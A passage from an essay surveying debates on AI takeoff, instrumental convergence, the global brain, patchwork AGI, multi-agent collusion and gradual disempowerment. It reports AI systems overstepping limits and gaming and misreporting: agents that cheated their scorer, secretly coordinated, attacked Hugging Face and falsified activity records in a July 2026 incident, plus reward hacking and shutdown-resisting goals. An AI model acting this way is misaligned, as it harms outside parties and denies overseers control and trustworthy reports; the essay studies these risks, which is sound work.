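They also disagreed about whether a highly intelligent machine could have a stupid goal, such as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought it could, and that it would be unlikely to change this goal. Goertzel replied that real minds are partly driven by unconscious processes, so their goals drift as they interact with the world. He expected them to drift away from goals like this one, but had no rigorous argument for it. Drift is not very reassuring, because an AI could also drift away from valuing joy, growth and choice.

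The mindplex came up when they discussed Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had argued that advanced AIs would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals, whatever those goals were. Goertzel thought this was true only if separate AIs had to compete for resources. He thought it need not apply to a mindplex, whose members would be less separate from one another than people are.

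Muehlhauser replied that the argument had never depended on competition. Any system that makes plans will find that resources help with almost any goal, and a superhuman one will find ways around rules that hold it back. Goertzel objected that carefully designed AIs may not adopt a strategy just because it is useful for many goals. That is fair, but Muehlhauser's argument is stronger in the case of the mindplex. Even if its members cooperate perfectly and so have no reason to fight each other, as a group they still need energy and materials that people also use.

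Their disagreement about the "AI Nanny", Goertzel's later name for an AI guardian like the steward, matters even more. Muehlhauser and Salamon had written that its builders would probably have to work out how to keep its goals stable through radical self-modification. Goertzel thought they could make it much more intelligent than people without designing it to modify itself radically. Muehlhauser answered that an advanced AI would want to improve itself to achieve its goals better. Neither man had experimental evidence, but if Muehlhauser was right, the steward would lose its main advantage over a Friendly AI.

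At the end of the exchange, Goertzel said that both sides relied heavily on intuition. He believed strongly that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could fully defend by reason only the claim that it might. He also said that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, whereas stopping somebody else's takes a very strong argument or a lot of hysteria. This describes modern societies accurately, but it is a poor rule for a project that could harm people who never agreed to it.

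### The global brain in his recent writing

In the recent book *The Consciousness Explosion*, Goertzel makes the global brain central again. He expects early AGI systems to form a network with groups of people and narrower AI programs. He thinks this network, rather than any individual AI system or robot, will become superintelligent. In 2012 he had valued the global brain mostly as an influence on a young AI.

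He has also redefined the mindplex as a more intimate collection of minds, which each have their own goals and knowledge but can put thoughts directly into one another, exchange copies of themselves, and merge and separate again. He argues that a "machine takeover" would look very different if people became the machines slowly enough to feel that they were turning into a new kind of humanity. This may be true, but people can also more easily accept a slow change without ever deciding on it. He had made a similar point to Heylighen in 2011, when he worried that people might stop wanting the freedom they were losing.

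Goertzel's plan also leaves his worry about power blocs unresolved. He accuses the largest technology companies and some governments of trying to create a Singularity that they control. Including everyone in the global brain doesn't prevent this, because billions of people can take part and still have very little say in what it does if a few companies own the AI systems that do most of its thinking.

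## One machine or a network: where superintelligence would arise

Goertzel's worry about power blocs is most serious if one bloc could get far ahead of everyone else and stay there. That depends on how quickly a machine can improve itself and how easily rivals can copy the improvements. Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Heylighen and the economist Robin Hanson have argued about this on and off since 1998.

### The debate on Vinge's Singularity

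Hanson found that conversations about Vinge's Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea critically. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that he invited 34 people to comment on it and 13 did, including Yudkowsky. Good, Stock and Heylighen were invited but did not contribute. Vinge answered the comments, and the discussion continued on the Extropians list for two weeks in September 1998.

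Hanson objected mainly to the timing. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), he wrote that most people accept that such changes are possible over a billion years, whereas Vinge thought them likely over a few years. Vinge had acknowledged that the transition might be slower, but Hanson wanted an argument for a fast one.

The best one he could find came from Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*. The exchange about it survives in a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Yudkowsky's argument has three premises:

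1. Human engineers double the speed of computers about every two years.
2. Computers will eventually be as good as people at this work and will take it over.
3. A computer that runs twice as fast does the same research in half the time.

The machines' first doubling then takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

after which the speed would be infinite. Physical limits would prevent that, but computers might become enormously faster before they reached those limits.

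Hanson replied that research had not worked this way so far. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time had not fallen to match. He believed adding hardware researchers had not shortened it in proportion either, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He didn't think anyone would expect the doubling time to halve if the number of researchers doubled next year.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to forecast. The series left out factors he considered more important, such as machines that think better and not just faster. He also said that with a computer as powerful as a brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project, he could build a machine with transhuman abilities within five years. He expected the Singularity between an hour and a year after that. These estimates show how confident he was, but they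 are not evidence that he was right.

Damien Sullivan, another commentator, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he doubted that they could have built the current ones without the earlier ones. The feedback Yudkowsky described had therefore begun long before, and it had produced exponential growth with a roughly constant doubling time rather than an explosion.

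### When improvements get harder

The weak point is the phrase "the same research" in the third premise. Hanson thought people tend to make the easiest improvements first, in which case each doubling takes more work than the one before. Suppose it takes d times as much. The machines are twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes d/2 times as long as the last, and the total time in years is

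2 × (1 + d/2 + (d/2)² + (d/2)³ + …)

This sum is finite if d is less than 2. The results for different values of d are:

| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The same (d = 1) | 4 years | Explosion after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 7.5 years | Explosion after 8 years |
| Twice as much | 20 years | Steady exponential growth |
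| 3 times as much | 227 years | Growth slows down |

Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out an explosion. Improvements can get harder and still lead to one, as in the second row, as long as they get harder more slowly than the machines get faster.

The history of computing up to 1998 looks most like the third row. Chip designers had better tools and more colleagues every year, yet they still took about as long to double chip speed, so the work each doubling required must have grown about as fast as their ability. But people were doing most of the thinking, and they were not getting any faster at it.

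Vinge described an even slower possibility in his reply to the commentators, though he didn't claim it was true. He called it Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, the rule that engineers fit about twice as many components on a chip every couple of years. Under Murphy's Counterpoint, software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware doubles every two years, software that took 20 years to reach some level needs another 20 to become twice as effective, and another 40 to double again. Vinge said he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if engineers went on designing large systems step by step, and on the Singularity if the most powerful systems came to resemble animals more than engineered products. Today's trained models are much closer to the second description.

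### A network can also be fast

Whether superintelligence would arise in one machine or a network is a separate question from how suddenly it would arise. In September 1998, Vinge ranked the possibilities on the Extropians list. He put a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution" first. This means a sudden rise spread over a great many small parts. His second possibility was that there would be no Singularity, because engineers would never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification and Stock's Metaman, which Vinge thought would develop gently, tied for third.

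In an essay attached to his reply, Vinge described what such a distributed system might be like. Billions of nodes around the world, many of them superhuman, would reason together. They would merge into very large minds to work on a hard problem, then split into smaller ones when that was more efficient. Vinge compared this to bacteria, which exchange genes so freely that the losers of a competition still contribute to later solutions. He found the prospect frightening because it would undermine the idea of a lasting self, but thought it need not be cruel.

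Sullivan had a much slower network in mind. He argued that companies were already superintelligences, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. On his account, language, writing, money and law had produced the Singularity over centuries, and direct links between brains would make firms more efficient without changing much about how they work. Companies do solve problems that are beyond any individual, but only as fast as their people can confer, and Sullivan had no argument that a firm made up of machines would have to be as slow.

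The speed of the transition matters for safety whether superintelligence arises in one machine or a network. Vinge thought a slow transition would be much safer and hoped for one. He especially feared a sudden one during an arms race between two states that both believed the first to build a superintelligence would win permanently. As they spied on each other, they would take greater and greater risks.

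### Goertzel's slow rise

By October 2000, Goertzel was part of this disagreement too. In the message to the Extropians about his exchange with Goertzel on SL4, Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel seemed to expect a Friendly AI to become more intelligent slowly and to still operate within a human economy. Yudkowsky expected its intelligence to rise very rapidly.

People have time to notice the faults of an AI that grows slowly within an economy, and they can refuse to deal with it because it has to trade with them for electricity and computers. They have neither the time nor the bargaining power if an AI rises within days.

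Yudkowsky hoped either to change Goertzel's mind or to persuade him to design for a rapid rise anyway. Designing for a rapid rise can make sense even if one is unlikely. If it has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would do 1,000 units of damage without extra precautions, then precautions that prevent the damage save 50 units on average. They would be worth taking if their own drawbacks amounted to 10 units.

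This reasoning is sound if the precautions do no harm when the rise is slow, but they could. A team that expects a rapid rise has reason to keep its work secret so that nobody copies a dangerous design. If the rise is slow, secrecy mostly prevents outsiders from finding the team's mistakes. Goertzel's later preference for open development fits the expectation of a slow rise much better than that of a rapid one.

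### Could one team outgrow the world?

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that help improve one another, and it keeps the improvements to itself. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

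His test case was Engelbart, whose hypertext system was an ancestor of the global brain. Hanson's argument runs as follows:

1. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he understood in detail what those tools would look like.
2. He led a skilled team that worked on this for years, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext.
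3. The team still did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.
4. The reason is that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.
5. AI will be similar, so no small team or single machine will outgrow the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not feed back strongly enough into toolmaking. He called this factor "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of production. He thought it explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

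A standard formula for speeding up part of a job shows how much this could matter. If tools do a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If Engelbart's tools had made a fifth of his team's work ten times as fast, the team as a whole would have been only 1.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast tools would have raised this to just 1.25. If machines do 95 per cent of the work ten times as fast, the work as a whole goes about 7 times as fast, and this can rise to 20 times as the machines improve. Engelbart's failure is therefore weak evidence about a machine that does nearly all the research itself, but much better evidence while people still have to do an important part of it.

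The fourth premise has a different problem. Small insights may well need a community, but a company with enough computers could create its own by running thousands of copies of its best AI researcher. The copies would share all their findings, but only with one another. Although this system would be structured as a network, it would affect everyone else as a single machine would.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Some of them are:

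| The leader pulls away when | Rivals keep up when |
|---|---|
| Each win makes the next one easier | They can find out how the leader did it |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Quality depends on many small ones |
| The law stops competitors from sharing designs | Competitors use common standards |
| Seizing a resource costs far less than it is worth | Competitors need supplies from one another |

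Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it, so they disagreed about how much each factor would matter for AI. Hanson did not see why AIs should have a bigger cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. He pointed out that the first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry spread more evenly, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. Yudkowsky thought the rise of the human brain was the better comparison. By Hanson's own count, there have been at most three storms of mutual improvement that changed the world's rate of growth. With so few cases, the answer depends almost entirely on which comparison is chosen.

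Hanson and Yudkowsky cleared up one confusion about the word "unfriendly", which Hanson had at first used for any competitor that dominated all the others. Yudkowsky objected that a mind could be more powerful than everyone else and still be friendly, if it didn't kill people or tell them what to do. He was right that power and bad intentions are different things. But if a mind turns out to be unfriendly, people have a remedy only if it isn't more powerful than everyone else.

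### Heylighen's case for diminishing returns

Heylighen thought superintelligence was more likely to arise in a network than in a single machine. In "Return to Eden?" (2014), he argued that a machine trying to improve itself on its own would run into diminishing returns. Goertzel replied that Heylighen had not shown a benevolent global brain to be more likely than a dominant AI.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a paper from August of that year, makes the case again with today's language models in mind:

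1. Dealing with the real world takes knowledge as well as computing power.
2. Language models have already absorbed most of the knowledge that people have written down.
3. New knowledge comes from observing the world and testing ideas in it.
4. A machine that rewrites its own programs becomes more efficient, but learns nothing new about the world.
5. Billions of people, helped by AI, robots and instruments such as microscopes, are much better placed to learn.

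He concludes that superintelligence is more likely to develop as a global brain in which people and AI make up for each other's limitations. He adds that more reasoning helps only up to a point with subjects such as markets and crime, because the information needed for exact predictions doesn't exist. No system, however intelligent, can predict exactly who will commit which crime and when.

The first four premises are a good argument against an isolated machine becoming superintelligent by thinking alone, but companies connect their machines to the Internet, to laboratories and to enormous numbers of users. The fifth premise is about where knowledge comes from and leaves open who ends up controlling it. If data from the world are the scarce resource, the company with the most users collects the most data, which may help it get further ahead. A machine also would not need perfect predictions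 to become powerful, just as a trader can become very rich by being right slightly more often than everyone else.

AI research may also be less affected by these limits than most subjects. Heylighen accepts that computing power greatly improves performance in coding and theorem proving, and much of AI research consists of writing programs and testing them on a computer. However, he cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who found that AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions. The agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. This supports Heylighen for now, since the agents still lacked judgement, but two cases cannot show that AI agents will continue to lack it.

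His other evidence is weaker. He notes that work in the 1980s on programs that examined their own reasoning produced no spectacular advances. But those programs could not have written a better version of themselves, so their failure is little evidence about programs that can.

Goertzel's objection therefore still holds. Heylighen compares a global brain with an isolated machine, and the global brain wins easily. He needed to compare it with a machine that one company owns and that learns from the whole network.

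### Leads and feedback in 2026

Evidence about AI companies so far favours Hanson. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps an index that combines many tests of AI capability, and the median time at the top is about seven weeks. Open models, which anybody can download and run, are about four months behind the best. Ideas evidently leak between companies, and no company has made its lead permanent.

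This doesn't mean power is spreading to everybody. The lead passes among a few very rich companies, and downloading an open model doesn't give someone a data centre to run it in. The index also can't cover systems that a company uses privately before outsiders have tested them.

The larger difficulty is that the significance of a four-month lag depends on how growth proceeds. A follower might be four months behind a leader on the same path and copy nothing. If growth is steady, with a doubling time of two years, the leader is always about 12 per cent ahead. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the last, as in the first row of the earlier table, the follower has completed only three doublings when the leader finishes its tenth. The leader's machines are then 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and the follower's only 8 times. Today's short lag is reassuring only if growth stays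 roughly steady, or if copying speeds up along with everything else.

Whether progress will stay steady depends on how much AI now contributes to its own improvement. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops were getting stronger but were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. In terms of the table, the work seems to be getting harder faster than AI speeds it up, so progress would slow if companies stopped adding people, chips and money. Nobody knows whether the loops will eventually sustain themselves.

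For now, this supports Hanson more than Yudkowsky, though what Yudkowsky described could still happen. If the same company stayed ahead for longer, or open models fell further behind, that would be evidence for his view.

### Why a machine might have no values of its own

Goertzel's objection was also about benevolence, and most of Heylighen's 2026 paper concerns what an AI would want. He defines values as systematic preferences, the criteria by which someone consistently chooses one option over another. He then argues that a machine has none of its own:

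1. Living things are autopoietic, so they have to keep producing and repairing themselves or they die.
2. Natural selection has given them drives that help them survive. Because they compete for resources, it has also made many of them selfish and eager to dominate.
3. An AI does not produce its own components. The staff and equipment of a data centre keep it running, and if the electricity failed it would just stop, without trying to get it back.
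4. People select AI for its usefulness, so it has acquired no drive to survive or dominate. It takes its goals from its users.

The second step relies on what Campbell, Heylighen's co-author in 1995, called vicarious selectors, mechanisms that act in place of natural selection, before it can. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Pain, fear and curiosity work in similar ways, and in people, beliefs and social norms add further layers. Heylighen stresses that no single measure combines them all. A hungry person, for example, may eat without restraint and worry about their weight an hour later.

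Heylighen calls an AI "allotelic", meaning that its goals come from somebody else. He thinks it also lacks feelings, since nothing in a conversation can threaten or help it. A language model instead has preferences learned from human writing and from people's ratings of its answers.

Ambition has its own evolutionary history, and a machine can reason well without being ambitious. This is a good reply to anyone who expects an intelligent machine to want power because intelligent people often do. But a machine that doesn't care about itself can still be dangerous, because a goal it takes from a user can give it a reason to stop people from switching it off, as with the machine Hibbard described in 2001.

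Selecting a system for usefulness does not make it safe either. Heylighen himself warns that it makes AI sycophantic. He describes people who became psychotic or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged their delusions. The chatbots did harm because users like to hear that they are right, not because the chatbots had a selfish drive.

The argument creates a problem for the global brain, because Heylighen had earlier called global society autopoietic to a degree. If values come from autopoiesis, the global brain is a better candidate for having values of its own than any language model. It might come to protect its own survival and growth, even if that harmed the people in it. He could answer with Edmonds's argument that natural selection cannot work on a single global system. That would make the global brain safer, but also less likely to work as a brain.

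### The argument from the frame problem

An AI might still pursue power as a means to a goal somebody gave it. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything, including people, into paperclips. The example depends on two claims that Goertzel and Muehlhauser had already argued over. One is the orthogonality thesis, that a highly intelligent agent can have practically any goal. The other is Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources, now usually called instrumental convergence.

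Heylighen rejects both because of the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might turn out to be relevant. He illustrates it with chess. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns in a game, there are

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible games, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess does. An intelligent system therefore needs some way to ignore nearly all of them, and in living things their values do this job. Language models learned to do it from human writing, so in his view they learned human values along with human knowledge. Asked to complete "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong". If someone asked it to design a paperclip factory, he puts the chance of it proposing human flesh as a raw material at zero.

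He adds that a machine obsessed with paperclips could never remove every obstacle. It would have to consider hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and how its remedies for each might interfere with the others. Metal beams, for instance, keep out termites but rust.

The chess example counts against his argument. Nobody can examine 10⁸⁸ games, but chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades because they only need to find better moves than their opponents. Similarly, a machine seeking power would not need a complete list of obstacles. It could deal with the biggest ones first, as generals and companies do.

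Seeking power is also a good way to avoid the frame problem. People save money without listing everything that might go wrong, because they know money will help with most problems. An agent that cannot foresee its obstacles has even more reason to acquire something that helps against nearly any of them. If anything, the frame problem therefore makes instrumental convergence more plausible.

Heylighen is partly right about language models. They learned a great deal about human values, so Bostrom's paperclip machine describes them poorly. But someone can judge well what is relevant without caring about what is right, as a competent burglar does. Heylighen thinks published texts hardly ever contain plans for murder or theft, which overlooks crime novels, court reports and many histories. He also says that developers need guardrails to stop models from explaining how to build bombs, and that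 users sometimes get around them. Developers wouldn't need these guardrails if harmful answers were as improbable as he suggests.

Heylighen's examples show models answering questions, but the risk lies mostly in what a model does when it has a task to finish. The models that METR caught cheating did so even though they could identify what users wanted. Developers had trained them further with rewards for success, which can favour steps that no decent human author would recommend. Heylighen accepts that reward hacking is a real problem and sees it as a reason not to give an AI a single rigid goal, but training that rewards success at a task already pushes a model some way towards having one.

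### An exception for machines that copy themselves

Heylighen makes one large exception, for AI agents that could copy themselves with variations. Natural selection would then act on them, and those that made the most copies would spread, whether or not they were useful to anyone. They might compete with people for electricity. He compares them to a computer virus intelligent enough to adapt, and therefore thinks it would be unwise to give agents the ability to replicate.

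On his own theory, this is how machines would get values of their own. A network makes this danger worse because a global brain full of AI agents, running on computers with millions of different owners, gives selection a large and varied population to act on, while a single guarded machine gives it very little.

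## Risk from many AI agents acting together

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many minds whose combined performance in many very general fields "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". He distinguished it from two kinds that a single mind could have. A speed superintelligence thinks as a person does but much faster, and a quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and much better.

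A collective is especially good at tasks that split into parts, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. A thousand people can check a thousand contracts in the time one person needs for one, but they can't speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the last. A mind a thousand times as fast could do both jobs quickly. Greater speed or numbers may not help with a problem that needs an idea no human mind could have.

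Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence is hard to meet, because the current cognitive systems that a group must outperform include companies, markets and scientific institutions. A large company can do far more than any of its employees and still fall far short of the definition. A group of machines could be dangerous long before it met the definition.

### General intelligence from limited agents

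Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is an AGI on its own. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as web search or a program that runs code.

It starts from the uneven skills of AI models, which can solve very hard problems and then make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. Developers make agents more specialised still by giving them different tools and instructions. Cost also favours a mixture. Suppose the best model charges 10 units per task, and a specialist that can handle nine tasks out of ten charges 1. A program that sends each task to the cheapest capable agent pays an average of

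(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.9 units

which is less than a fifth of what the best model would charge for everything.

Tomašev and colleagues use a financial report as their example:

1. Agent A divides up the work and asks Agent B for data.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures.
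5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can produce a report that no member could produce alone. Specialisation can greatly improve the result. If a report needs four skills and a generalist gets each part right 70 per cent of the time, the whole report is right 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). Specialists who get each part right 95 per cent of the time raise this to 81 per cent. But errors also accumulate, and at 95 per cent per step a job with 20 steps succeeds only 36 per cent of the time.

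The example shows that a group of agents can have a skill its members lack, as an office can. It doesn't show general intelligence, since this group can write financial reports and perhaps little else. A generally intelligent network would need agents to form new groups for new tasks without an engineer planning each one. Tomašev and colleagues think common communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, could make this possible by letting agents find one another and exchange work. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains difficult, but if it becomes very easy, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

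The change could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if somebody introduces a much better program for assigning tasks. It might not need a central coordinator, because agents could buy skills from one another. Machines can also exchange information faster than human organisations can, and a coordinator can deal with every member directly instead of through layers of managers.

Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not manage software tasks that take a person three hours, but this premise has weakened since the paper appeared. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it completed tasks of that length half the time. If single systems keep improving like this, one of them may become generally capable before any network does.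 The argument from cost would hold even then, since companies would still prefer cheap agents for easy work.

A patchwork AGI could include people. Tomašev and colleagues say that a network would still qualify, in a weaker sense, if it set the goals and organised the work while giving people only narrow tasks. This closely resembles a global brain in which people have become minor parts. The paper's long reference list includes a 2019 article on decentralised AI that Goertzel co-wrote, but no work on the global brain. Tomašev and colleagues cite Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal that superintelligence would come from many limited AI services as the precedent for their idea. The resemblance to the global brain is not evidence of influence, because similar ideas can arise independently.

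### Governing a market of agents

Nobody may notice when a patchwork AGI arrives, because no single system crosses a threshold that a test could detect. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems beyond any member, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a great deal of information. They propose four layers of protection:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
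|---|---|---|
| Market design | Give agents reasons to behave safely | Separation from the open Internet, taxes on harmful activity, automatic halts |
| Safety of each agent | Keep unreliable agents out | Tests against manipulation, a dependable way to switch an agent off |
| Monitoring | Catch behaviour nobody foresaw | Human overseers, analysis of who communicates with whom |
| Regulation | Make owners answerable | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated computing power |

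One measure would charge agents a fee for adding text to a shared database, and the fee would rise with how much the text repeats what is already there. Another would require an agent to deposit money before taking a risky job. The agent would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had behaved maliciously or negligently. A third would give every agent an identity that nobody could forge, linked to a legal owner.

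Several layers of protection work much better than one if they fail for unrelated reasons. If each of four layers misses a danger 10 per cent of the time, all four miss it with probability 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. But if there is also a 2 per cent chance that something disables all four at once, the overall risk is at least 2 per cent, or 200 times higher. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that this could happen if a powerful company, or the patchwork AGI itself, captured the central institutions that run the market. A group of agents might also overwhelm its human overseers with more requests than they could check.

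The market has to affect the outside world to be useful, but every connection gives agents a possible way out. Safety checks can also make an agent slower and more expensive, and customers may then choose an unsafe rival, so the researchers want agents with safety certificates to command higher prices. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes its own institutions for an economy of agents but says they don't solve this problem. Its design also cannot detect a cluster of agents turning into an AGI, because it monitors only individual agents and pairs of them.

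Tomašev and colleagues think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate messages between agents more easily than thoughts inside a model. This is plausible for a designed market that records every exchange, but much less plausible for agents that find their own ways to communicate. Even 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs that could communicate.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

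Testing agents one at a time can miss faults that appear only when they meet. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide these faults into three types, which differ mainly in what the agents want:

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to work together | Two delivery agents each assume that the other has booked the lorry |
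| Conflict | Agents with different goals harm each other or waste resources | Purchasing agents hoard a scarce part so that rivals can't get it |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate when people want them to compete or check each other | Pricing programs keep the price of petrol high |

Collusion doesn't require a secret agreement. Suppose two petrol stations buy petrol at €1.60 a litre and use programs to set their prices. If both charge €1.70, each sells 1,000 litres a day and earns €100. If both charge €1.80, each sells 900 litres and earns €180. One station could take all the customers by charging €1.79 and earn €342 a day, but only until the other responded. If the rival's program matches the new price within five minutes, the first station gains only about 56 cents, and competition may then push both back to €100 a day. Both programs can therefore learn to keep the price at €1.80 without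 communicating.

Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by monitoring the market. Hammond and colleagues include the German retail petrol market among their case studies of collusion. The programs in such cases need not be faulty. Each does what its owner wants, and customers pay higher prices as a result.

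Hammond and colleagues also list conditions that make failures more likely. Agents may know different things, or be unable to make promises that others trust. Competition may favour agents with harmful traits, which is also why Heylighen warned against agents that copy themselves. The group may also begin to act like an agent with its own goals.

These failures need different remedies, which can conflict. Better communication helps agents with a common goal and can settle some conflicts, but it also makes collusion easier. For example, a company that uses one AI to check another's work needs the two to understand each other without colluding.

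### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks organised themselves without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 later joined the attack.

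Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat the program that scored them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked rather than to steal answers. They did so even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The agents soon formed something like an organisation. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Others passed on parts of their assignments. Some ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone, which makes this a clear case of collective intelligence.

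The agents worked on a narrow set of technical problems and were not a collective superintelligence, or even AGI. They were also wrong about an important one of these problems, believing that the scoring program would check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI had not built that check, yet much of the agents' joint effort went into getting around it. When agents share information quickly, mistakes like this can also spread quickly.

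The incident is good evidence that developers cannot assume separate agents will stay separate, and that agents can cooperate against people's wishes without seeking power for its own sake. It is weaker evidence for the patchwork hypothesis, because all the agents ran inside one company, on similar tasks and with the same reason to cheat, whereas Tomašev and colleagues have in mind agents with many owners and different skills. Most of the agents OpenAI started also never used the message board, though some may not have found it.

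It also shows how hard a collective can be to recognise. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that only one or two agents were earlier thought to be involved. Reading the 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take more than 580 hours. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the agents' activity records they evaluated. A market whose safety depends on complete and accurate records would have to prevent such falsification.

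### When institutions no longer need people

People could lose control without any agent disobeying or attacking anyone. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose a reason to look after them.

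A simple model shows the effect on a government that cares only about its revenue. Let R be its revenue, h the share of it that depends on human work, and f the share of workers who would stop working in protest. The most it would give up to prevent the protest is

f × h × R

If revenue is 100 and human work produces 80 per cent of it, the government would concede up to 40 when half the workers are willing to stop working. If machines do most of the work and people produce only 4 per cent, it would concede up to 2. The workers are just as united and angry, but they have lost nearly all their bargaining power.

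Real governments also face elections, and companies face consumers who can buy elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken these controls too, and that losing control in one area would cause people to lose it in others. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its wealth on changing public opinion. This can lead to changes in the law that make the company richer.

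The FAQ argues that people control the global brain because they are its parts and could stop using it. The difficulty discussed earlier is that people would find it hard to leave together. AI agents also pose a serious problem for this argument, because being part of a system gives people power over it only if the system can't easily do without them. If AI agents write the messages, do the work and trade with one another, the network could keep running even if everybody left.

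People can also have power without being needed, however. Pensioners have considerable political influence in many democracies although most no longer work, which shows that votes and legal rights can protect people who produce little. But pensioners live among workers, officials and soldiers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so the example can't show what would happen if hardly anybody were needed.

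*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, calls the argument about the economy "unconvincing as stated", since people without jobs could still live on income from shares, or governments could tax AI companies and distribute the money. Its writer does find one version of the overall threat, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, interesting and maybe plausible.

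This would keep people from poverty, but it might not preserve their influence. Suppose all investments earn 5 per cent a year. People spend part of the return, so their wealth grows by 2 per cent, while AI companies reinvest everything. After 50 years people are about 2.7 times as rich as before, but their wealth compared with the companies' has fallen to

(1.02 / 1.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 23 per cent

of what it was. Their property and their benefits also depend on a state that enforces the law, which is one of the institutions that may no longer need them. The reply is stronger if people secure these rights while governments still depend on their work.

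*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption that accounts of gradual disempowerment generally make, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. People who lose their jobs may vote for restrictions, strike or stop buying things, and any of these could slow AI companies down. But the resistance has to come early enough. In the model above, a protest that would cause the government a loss of 40 at the beginning causes a loss of only 2 at the end, and gradual change gives people no obvious moment to start resisting.

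### Better groups as protection

Some researchers want more collective intelligence because groups also prevent disasters. Yang and Sandberg (2023) argue in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* that the outcome of almost any catastrophe depends on how well groups of people perform. During a pandemic, for example, scientists have to share findings, governments coordinate policies, and millions of people change their habits. They compare collective intelligence to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps whether the danger is a gust of wind or a shaky leg.

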